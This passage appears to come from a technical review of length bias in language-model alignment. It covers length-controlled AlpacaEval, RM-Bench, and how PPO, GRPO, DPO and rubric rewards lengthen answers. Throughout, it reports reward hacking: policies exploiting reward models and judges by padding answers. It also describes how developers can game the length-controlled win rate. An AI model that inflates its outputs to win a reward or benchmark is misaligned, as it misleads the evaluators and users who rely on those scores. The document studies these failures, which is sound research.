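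Hu and colleagues' data suggest that correcting for length can also remove a real improvement in quality. When they asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers, people preferred these to references of similar length 58.9% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was only 49.4%. For answers that GPT-4 had simply made more detailed, the two figures were much closer, at 56.0% and 54.1%.

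Hu and colleagues also criticise the length-controlled rate for differing by 7 to 24 points from human votes on answers of unequal length. That difference is weaker evidence against the rate, because the votes include the effect of length that the correction is meant to remove.

The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model to separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has both. One model in the paper wrote answers that were on average 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it started from. If nearly all of its answers were longer than the baseline's, its length-controlled score would be mostly extrapolation.

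Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted many more wins at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

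### Pairs in which style favours the wrong answer

Reward models are easier to test, because researchers can choose which answers the models score. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has about 1,300 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In normal ones, both answers have the same style, and in hard ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

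One example question is about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that mentioned quantum superposition and 4.47 to an incorrect answer that differed only in saying "entanglement" instead. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the incorrect answer raised its score to 4.66.

The reward model with the best overall score was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. The 42-point drop from easy to hard shows how strongly style affected its judgments. The test is severe because the detailed chat answers are around ten times as long as the concise ones, and few ordinary preference pairs differ that much in length.

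*RM-Bench* also tested DPO-trained models by using their implicit rewards as scores. On each of four preference datasets, the DPO model was two to five points more accurate overall than a separate reward model trained on the same data. But implicit rewards can still be biased by style. Tülu 2 13B, trained with DPO, was right in 86.9% of easy comparisons and only 37.7% of hard ones.

### Which controls are in use in 2026?

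Length-controlled AlpacaEval remains a common test for new variants of DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it as the main measure and also reports the raw win rate and average length. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both the length-controlled and raw win rates. RM-Bench is still in use too, and *AdaJudge* (2026) uses it to test a new design for reward models.

Arena has also kept style control. In the online discussion *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026, was missing from the public style-control data, and Arena's staff added it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a correction similar to style control, also from May 2026, for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the conversation.

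Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, also measures how people respond to a model's work, such as whether they download the files it produces.

### Testing a claim to have fixed length bias

A model's length-controlled win rate often exceeds its raw one simply because the model writes shorter answers than the baseline, though *SimPO* (2024) treats this pattern as strong evidence that a method barely exploits length. Falcon 7B, one of the weakest models on the leaderboard of Dubois and colleagues, rose from 2.1% to 4.0% with length control. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, length control raised ordinary DPO's win rate with Llama 3 8B (from 39.5% to 41.8%) but lowered it with Gemma 2 9B (from 70.4% to 66.9%), although the answers were almost equally long.

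*AdaDPO* (2026) offers better evidence for its variant of DPO. Across 16 combinations of learning rate and β, it had a higher controlled win rate than ordinary DPO in 13 and shorter answers in 12. This makes a lucky choice of settings less likely, but the win rates still depend on one LLM judge and one regression. A convincing claim should pass several further tests:

- The corrected model should beat the uncorrected one when their answers are equally long. Otherwise it can be impossible to separate a change in quality from a change in length. In one experiment in *BA-DPO* (2026), the judge ranked all the methods in order of answer length, so the lower score of the corrected model could have come from lost quality or just from lost words.
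- The improvement should also appear in human votes or in tests that need no judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Those measures need checking for length bias too. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* notes that short answers can inflate scores for factual precision.
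- The method shouldn't create a bias towards short answers. *BA-DPO* found that DPO with a length penalty removed 77% to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but left the policy preferring the shorter answer in the test pairs. A good test therefore includes pairs in which the longer answer really is better.
- Researchers should check the answers that a policy writes after training or best-of-N selection with the corrected reward, since Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot certify a correction. They recommend using at least two reference models and reporting correctness along with any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works that they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

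## What does reinforcement learning do with a reward for length?

When a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, reinforcement learning makes the language model's answers longer, and it can greatly amplify the bias. In the earlier example, with a reward of 0.02 per token and $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra tokens multiply an answer's relative probability under the optimal policy by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4.

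How much the average answer grows also depends on how much the lengths vary to begin with. Suppose that the reference model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths with standard deviation $s$, that every token earns the same reward $a$, and that nothing else affects the reward. The optimal policy then has the same spread of lengths, but its average is higher by

$$\Delta = \frac{a\,s^2}{\beta}$$

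With $s = 30$ tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 0.02 per token adds 180 tokens. The reward of 0.003 per token suggested by the small length gap in HH adds 27 tokens, or 108 if $s$ is 60. These figures aren't forecasts, because training usually stops short of the optimum and each extra token tends to add less reward as answers get longer.

### PPO on three datasets

Early work on RLHF noticed that answers got longer but mostly treated this as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They trained LLaMA-7B models on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies written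 by a language model, which was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the rejected ones.

The researchers grouped answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length bands and compared average rewards within each band. A change in length can't explain a gain within a band.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Share of the gain at equal length | Correlation of reward with length |
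|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27% | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on little data, because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The 53% for Stack may be too favourable to PPO, because the starting answers were already close to the 256-token limit and PPO had little room to gain reward by writing more.

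Like length-controlled win rates, the analysis can also attribute to length an improvement that came from useful content. For example, in one WebGPT question, the model had to choose which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, it chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added seven more sentences about magnets, glass, cups, salt and sand.

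The correlations in the table, calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, show roughly what a perfect optimiser would do. If reward and length are jointly normal, the optimal policy raises the average reward by $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$ and the average length by $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell)/\beta$. Length then accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the reward gain, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That would leave 48% of the gain at equal length on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 55% on RLCD. The measured shares are all lower, so PPO seems to have relied on length more than the reward model alone would predict. My best guess is that a small model learns to write longer answers sooner than it learns to write better ones, but this is hard to test with these data.

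### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content entirely:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the length of the answer and $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Twelve simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the RL-trained model's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. As a baseline, the researchers also took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model.

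| Method | WebGPT: win rate (tokens) | Stack: win rate (tokens) | RLCD: win rate (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. This tie does not clearly show that the learned reward taught the policy only to write more, because training for length must also have changed what the answers contained. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and still won more often.

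Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the reference model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model may do best by adding description. This fits the results for WebGPT and RLCD, where removing the penalty made the answers longer and less successful. The near-tie is still a problem for the evaluation, since win rates over the SFT model could not be used to distinguish a reward model trained on thousands of preferences from a word count.

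### Trying to stop the growth

Four of the study's interventions changed PPO itself. One raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Another subtracted the running mean from rewards and divided the result by their running standard deviation. A third added a length penalty, and the last replaced very long answers with other answers from the batch, so that training never reinforced the long ones.

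Three more methods changed the reward model's training data. Length balancing discarded pairs until the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by a given amount, such as 20 tokens, as often as it was shorter by that amount. Data augmentation added pairs that ranked any answer to the question, even a rejected one, above a good answer to a different question. The third method kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the total.

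The table gives the average length and the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means the study reports no result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| Intervention | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| No PPO (SFT model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
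| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Augmented data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards removed most of the added length and barely lowered the win rate, so a large part of that length had done little to improve the answers. No method worked on all three datasets. The best result came from balancing the Stack data, which produced a policy that wrote less than the SFT model and still beat standard PPO. PPO can evidently improve answers without lengthening them when the reward model can use features other than length.

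The KL penalty did less than the formula for the optimum might suggest. Tripling $\beta$ should cut the growth in length to a third, but on Stack and RLCD it hardly changed the length. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already found the penalty disappointing in a more controlled setting. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell as a policy moved away from its starting point. For RL, it followed

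$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\alpha$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller $d$ but did not improve the gold score at any given $d$, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. If it holds for length, a stronger penalty limits the bias mainly by limiting everything else that the policy learns too.

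### Why reward models rely on length

Always choosing the longer answer picked the preferred one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Trained reward models were more accurate, but balancing their training data for length removed much of that advantage.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
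| Balanced data | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Augmented data | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |
| Low-confidence pairs | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

Balancing left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. Some loss of accuracy was to be expected, because the balanced model had fewer pairs to learn from and could no longer exploit the fact that longer answers still won more often in the test pairs. Augmentation looks better, as it roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT without reducing accuracy.

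On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing. To find out why length was so persistent, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair over several epochs. For most pairs, it stayed near zero, so the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs that the model confidently ranked correctly, and the shorter one in pairs that it confidently ranked wrongly. Length seems to be an easy pattern for a reward model to pick up when it learns little else. A larger model, LLaMA-2 13B, was only slightly more accurate.

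Newer reward models can show the same tendency. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, the scores from a standard Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length on RM-Bench, where longer answers are no more likely to be correct. The training data did not obviously favor longer texts either, since the chosen texts averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, counting the prompt. But a few very long rejected answers could have raised the second average even if the longer answer won most pairs. The paper's best correction reduced the correlation only to 0.47.

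Balancing average lengths may therefore not solve the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the whole dataset. This removes the simplest cue, but the RLCD result suggests that even much stricter balancing can leave a strong correlation. Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, four of the five models tested were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose.

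### Length growth under GRPO

Responses still grow longer under newer algorithms. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a learned reward model. They tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts with an LLM judge. Only the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

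| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score (tokens) | AlpacaEval score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| | GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| | GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GRPO doubled the length of the answers on Arena-Hard. The smaller model gained 19 points on one benchmark and lost 6 on the other, so it's unclear whether its answers improved. The length-controlled score could be unreliable for answers nearly three times their original length, but the answers in the last row for each model are only slightly longer than the originals. They score about the same as the longer answers or better, so most of the extra text was unnecessary.

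The correction behind those rows multiplies each reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R(y_i) = \frac{R(y_i)}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt, so a question that needs long answers doesn't incur a larger penalty. Subtracting a length penalty would reward brevity equally in good and bad answers, while multiplying rewards it more in good ones. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for mathematics, cutting an answer from twice the average length to the average adds 0.135 to the reward of an answer worth 0.9 but only 0.015 to that of an answer worth 0.1. In the researchers' tests, every subtracted penalty led to very short answers and a lower task reward.

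For chat, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length loses 0.13% of its reward compared with one of average length. Such a small penalty can work because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. Once the answers score almost equally well, a tiny difference determines which ones training reinforces. The same sensitivity probably helps training amplify a slight preference for length. The KL coefficient was also only 0.001. With rewards between 0 and 1, a reward difference of 0.01 would change the odds between two answers by a factor of about 22,000 at the optimum.

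Reinforcement learning can lengthen even text that the judge never reads. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a language model to compare final answers, but most of the added length appeared in the preceding reasoning, which the reward could not have directly favoured for its length. The developers suggest that the model was using more computation to earn a better reward, as it does in mathematics, although chat prompts rarely need it. A bonus for answers and reasoning shorter than others in the same group reduced verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

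A year later, NVIDIA had the same problem again with *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small model for voice assistants and other fast conversations. Its reasoning and final answers both became considerably longer during reinforcement learning. Stronger length penalties controlled the growth, and alternately tightening and loosening them gave better accuracy.

### Rewards from a checklist

Answers can grow longer even without a learned preference for length. In rubric-based training, an LLM checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Most criteria ask for something to be present, so an answer can usually meet more of them by covering more ground. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this can make answers worse even when the LLM applies the rubric correctly.

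*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports one such case, in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The judge preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

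*Eat Your Precision* (2026) attributes this to rewarding recall without precision. Its alternative reward also requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. On a set of medical questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 10.6% to 68.0%, while its answers became shorter and covered about as much of the rubric.

However, shortening answers does not always make them more appropriate to the question. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one variant's answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate than those of the ordinary rubric-trained model. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, much as Gao and colleagues had found.

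### A length effect in GRPO's own formula

GRPO can also lengthen answers for a reason unrelated to what the reward favours. It gives each answer an advantage $A_i$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside the limits on step size, an update moves the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

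where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a bias in the division by $|y_i|$. Suppose that correct answers to a maths problem have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. Each token of a correct 100-token answer gets a push of 0.01, compared with 0.0025 in a 400-token answer, so training favours short correct answers. But each token of an incorrect 400-token answer also gets only a quarter of the penalty that it would get in a 100-token answer. Among incorrect answers, training therefore favours long ones.

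Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that almost every answer gets right or almost every answer gets wrong. The researchers compared the two versions on maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew under both versions as the reward rose, but under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made incorrect answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Some of the growth that researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning may therefore have come from GRPO's formula.

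Other evidence supports the mechanism but leaves its importance uncertain. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on correct and incorrect answers together produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO. However, harder problems could cause both the length and the errors. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, in a small test on 100 problems, GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212.

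*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that dividing by length usually has a minor effect in GRPO because the updates from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm in which correct answers dominate the updates, it makes answers shorter. Its effect under a learned reward is also hard to predict. If longer answers score above the group's average, dividing by length weakens the reinforcement of each of their tokens.

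PPO's formula has no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five of the open-source PPO implementations they checked. One was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues had used, so the code may have contributed to the growth in answer length in their experiments. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because answers did not get longer when Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3.

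## Does direct preference optimisation also lengthen answers?

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model and generates no text during training. Park and colleagues made the first detailed measurements. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH and on TL;DR with β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each trained policy. On average, these answers were about twice as long as those in the preference data, where the chosen answers were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones. Lower values of β gave longer answers.

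Much of the growth in length came early. In a run on HH with β = 0.1, the answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two passes, the answers kept getting longer and the policy kept moving away from the reference model, but the win rate never exceeded its early peak. A run with a length penalty improved steadily and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long, so most of the added length was unnecessary.

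Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which score well with a judge biased towards length, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. The judge played no part in training, so its bias can't have made the answers longer, but it could have inflated the early peak in the win rate.

Other experiments with DPO produced smaller increases, such as the roughly 40% that Hu and colleagues measured in Tülu 2. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports increases of 10% to 40% for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the average output of a 32B reasoning model from 6,273 to 7,839 tokens (25%), while the model became considerably worse at following explicit instructions. Part of the difference comes from the length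 of the original answers, since 40 extra tokens can double a short summary but hardly lengthen a long chain of reasoning.

### How much growth do the labels predict?

A gap of only three or four tokens between chosen and rejected answers could lead to a doubling in length because DPO's theoretical optimum amplifies the gap. As with RLHF, a constant reward of $a$ per token lengthens the average answer by $as^2/\beta$ at the optimum, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reference model's answer lengths.

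The preference data allow a rough estimate of $as^2$. Suppose that both answers in each pair are independent samples from the reference model and that the preference for length is weak. If the lengths differ by $d$ tokens, the longer answer wins with probability $\sigma(ad)$. The average gap $g$ between chosen and rejected answers is then

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[d\,\tanh\frac{ad}{2}\right] \approx \frac{a\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2} = as^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{as^2}{\beta} \approx \frac{g}{\beta}$$

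The predicted growth is just the gap in the data divided by β.

| β | HH (gap of 3.9 tokens) | TL;DR (gap of 2.7 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8 tokens | +5 tokens |
| 0.1 | +39 tokens | +27 tokens |
| 0.05 | +78 tokens | +54 tokens |

Answers in the data average about 78 tokens for HH and 37 for TL;DR. With β = 0.05, perfect training would therefore make HH answers twice as long and TL;DR summaries more than twice as long. With β = 0.1, HH answers would be 50% longer and TL;DR summaries 74% longer.

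This estimate is crude because Pythia did not write the answers in either dataset, their lengths are not normally distributed, and one epoch of training may not reach the optimum. Still, DPO could produce much of the growth in length that Park and colleagues saw just by faithfully fitting slightly biased labels.

The estimate also assumes that every extra token is worth the same, even at lengths that few or no preference pairs cover. Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the growth in length in how DPO generalises to those lengths.

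### The implicit reward on the policy's own answers

Park and colleagues tested whether the trained policies had learned a preference for length by comparing the implicit reward of many answers with the length of those answers. They found little or no relationship on answers from the preference dataset, but on answers that the policy itself had written, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. This range covers runs with β = 0.1 and various length penalties, including none.

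This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68, close to the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found for their separate reward models. DPO's implicit reward can therefore look unbiased on the data developers usually test it on and still rise with length on the answers users will see. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that a reward has no single degree of reliance on a feature, because the measured reliance also depends on which answers are tested.

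But the 30% to 46% probably overstates the bias. On a policy's own answers, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the KL divergence, and each additional token adds zero or more to it on average. If training changed only the model's choice of words, and each token added 0.1 on average, a 100-token answer would have a mean log-ratio of 10 and a 200-token answer one of 20, even though the policy has no preference for length. Length and implicit reward should therefore correlate somewhat in any policy that has moved away from its reference model.

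The regression can't separate this effect from a learned preference for length. The answers' lengths are better evidence, and they leave little doubt that the policies had moved towards lengths that were rare in their data.

### How offline training leads outside the data

Offline DPO can make answers outside its dataset more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, while the loss constrains only the answers in the dataset's pairs.

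Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a minimal example in which a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The preference data contain one comparison that A wins over B, one that B wins over A, and none that includes C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives A and B 50% each and never answers C and a policy that gives them 1% each and answers C 98% of the time therefore both minimise the loss.

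The RLHF objective would distinguish between these two policies, because its KL penalty applies to the answers the policy gives. A policy would gain from moving to C only if the reward model scored C highly enough to outweigh this penalty. In the DPO loss, β multiplies only the log-ratios of answers in the pairs, so it does not directly penalise moving to C. RLHF still has a problem with unfamiliar answers, since its reward model may score C much too highly.

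In a real language model, the same parameters produce every answer, so training on the pairs also changes answers that are not in them. Length is particularly sensitive to this. If a model has a 1% chance of ending its answer after each token, its answers average 100 tokens. If training lowers that chance by just half a percentage point, to 0.5%, the average doubles to 200. Many answers are then longer than any in the data, and no pair trains the model to stop at, say, token 400.

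Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also tested the three-answer argument in a toy setting. They used a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step of a tree, so they could calculate the probability of every possible sequence. They first gave the network supervised training on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, as expected if the loss does not determine where it goes. A single pair is an extreme case, but real preference data also cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

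They explain at the token level why lower values of β make the problem worse. In a DPO-trained model, a token's score includes the estimated value of whatever could follow it, which is a soft maximum over all possible next tokens. The data contain only a few of these continuations. If the model overestimates one it has never seen, the tokens leading up to it also score too highly. As β falls, the soft maximum approaches an ordinary maximum, so the most overrated continuation matters more. This may help explain why answers drift further at low β, but it doesn't by itself explain why they drift towards longer answers.

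### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

Drifting away from the data would do little harm if the answers kept improving, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether they did. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β, and compared DPO, IPO and a version of the SLiC-HF loss that includes the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models' summaries against those in the dataset.

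For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Policies with a low β often did best after only a quarter of an epoch. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for RLHF, and their formula for the gold score, $d(\alpha - b\log d)$, also fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence for a similar rise and fall than for the exact formula.

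DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and over-optimised less, which fits its objective of a fixed gap between the two answers. Larger models also over-optimised less. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC also produced a similar pattern in tests with Gemma 2 2B on HH.

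Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. A developer who watches only these common training statistics could therefore miss the decline and train well past the best checkpoint.

The researchers repeated the regression of the implicit reward on length for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variance in the smallest model and in policies that had stayed close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when it has limited capacity or can diverge only slightly from the reference model.

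The second result can be consistent with the finding that a lower β gives longer answers. The regression measures how much of the variation in reward is associated with length, and a policy close to its reference may have learned little besides length. As the policy moves further from the reference, it can learn other features while its answers continue to grow. Length also can't account for all of the over-optimisation, because the win rate rose and then fell even in runs with a length penalty.

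### Beam search

DPO's bias towards longer answers becomes more visible in a search for the answers that the policy makes most probable. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) did this in *From r to Q* with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step instead of sampling a single token. They prove that, at the optimum, searching for probable answers under the policy is equivalent to searching for answers with a high reward, adjusted for how likely the reference model is to write them.

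In one experiment, Pythia 2.8B was trained with DPO on the TL;DR dataset at three values of β, and GPT-4 compared 256 summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate by 10% to 15% over one beam. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

The growth in length is surprising because each extra token can only lower an answer's probability, so a search for probable answers would normally favour short ones. It also shows that a policy can write acceptable answers in ordinary use while giving high scores to much worse ones. Beam search exploits those scores much as best-of-N sampling exploits the errors of a separate reward model.

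### Length growth in iterative DPO

Iterative DPO addresses one weakness of offline training by using new answers from the current policy in each round. If the policy has started to write overlong answers, the new data will include them, and the labels can train it to write shorter ones. But if the labeller also favours length, each round makes the answers longer.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the win rate and the length of a 7B model's answers both rose rapidly over three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO. By the third round, its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and its length-controlled win rate was far below its raw win rate. Training for more epochs on the first round's data did not significantly increase the win rate further, so the rise depended on new answers and labels. Adding a length penalty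 prevented most of the growth in length.

*AIPO* (2024) also found substantial length exploitation when iterative DPO used the model's own answers. It notes that answers from one model tend to be similar, which makes them hard for a reward model to rank. When two answers are almost equally good, even a slight preference for length can decide which one is labelled as better.

The growth also follows from the formula for the optimal policy. In the procedure that *AIPO* describes, each round starts from the latest policy and uses it as the new reference model. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

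$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Three rounds with β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β = 0.033. In the earlier example of judges who pick the longer answer 55% of the time, the policy would give it 88% of the time after one round, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. The KL penalty limits each step but not the total distance. A labeller whose preference for length weakens in very long answers would slow the growth.

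### Does DPO lengthen answers more or less than PPO?

To compare DPO and PPO fairly, researchers would need to train the same starting model with each method on the same preference pairs and report answer lengths. Singhal and colleagues come closest, because they also ran DPO on the three datasets from their PPO experiments.

| Dataset | Before training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
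| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 164 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 248 tokens | 257 tokens |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 68 tokens | 94 tokens |

DPO lengthened answers on every dataset, but by less than PPO did. The increase was 49% of PPO's on WebGPT, 83% on Stack and 26% on RLCD. The Stack figure may be too high because PPO's answers were limited to 256 tokens.

This does not show that DPO is less biased. Its implicit reward picked the preferred answer less often than the separate reward model did (57% against 62% on WebGPT, 62% against 70% on Stack and 78% against 80% on RLCD), so it may have learned less about everything, including length. Models trained with the two algorithms can also end up at different distances from the reference model, even with the same nominal β.

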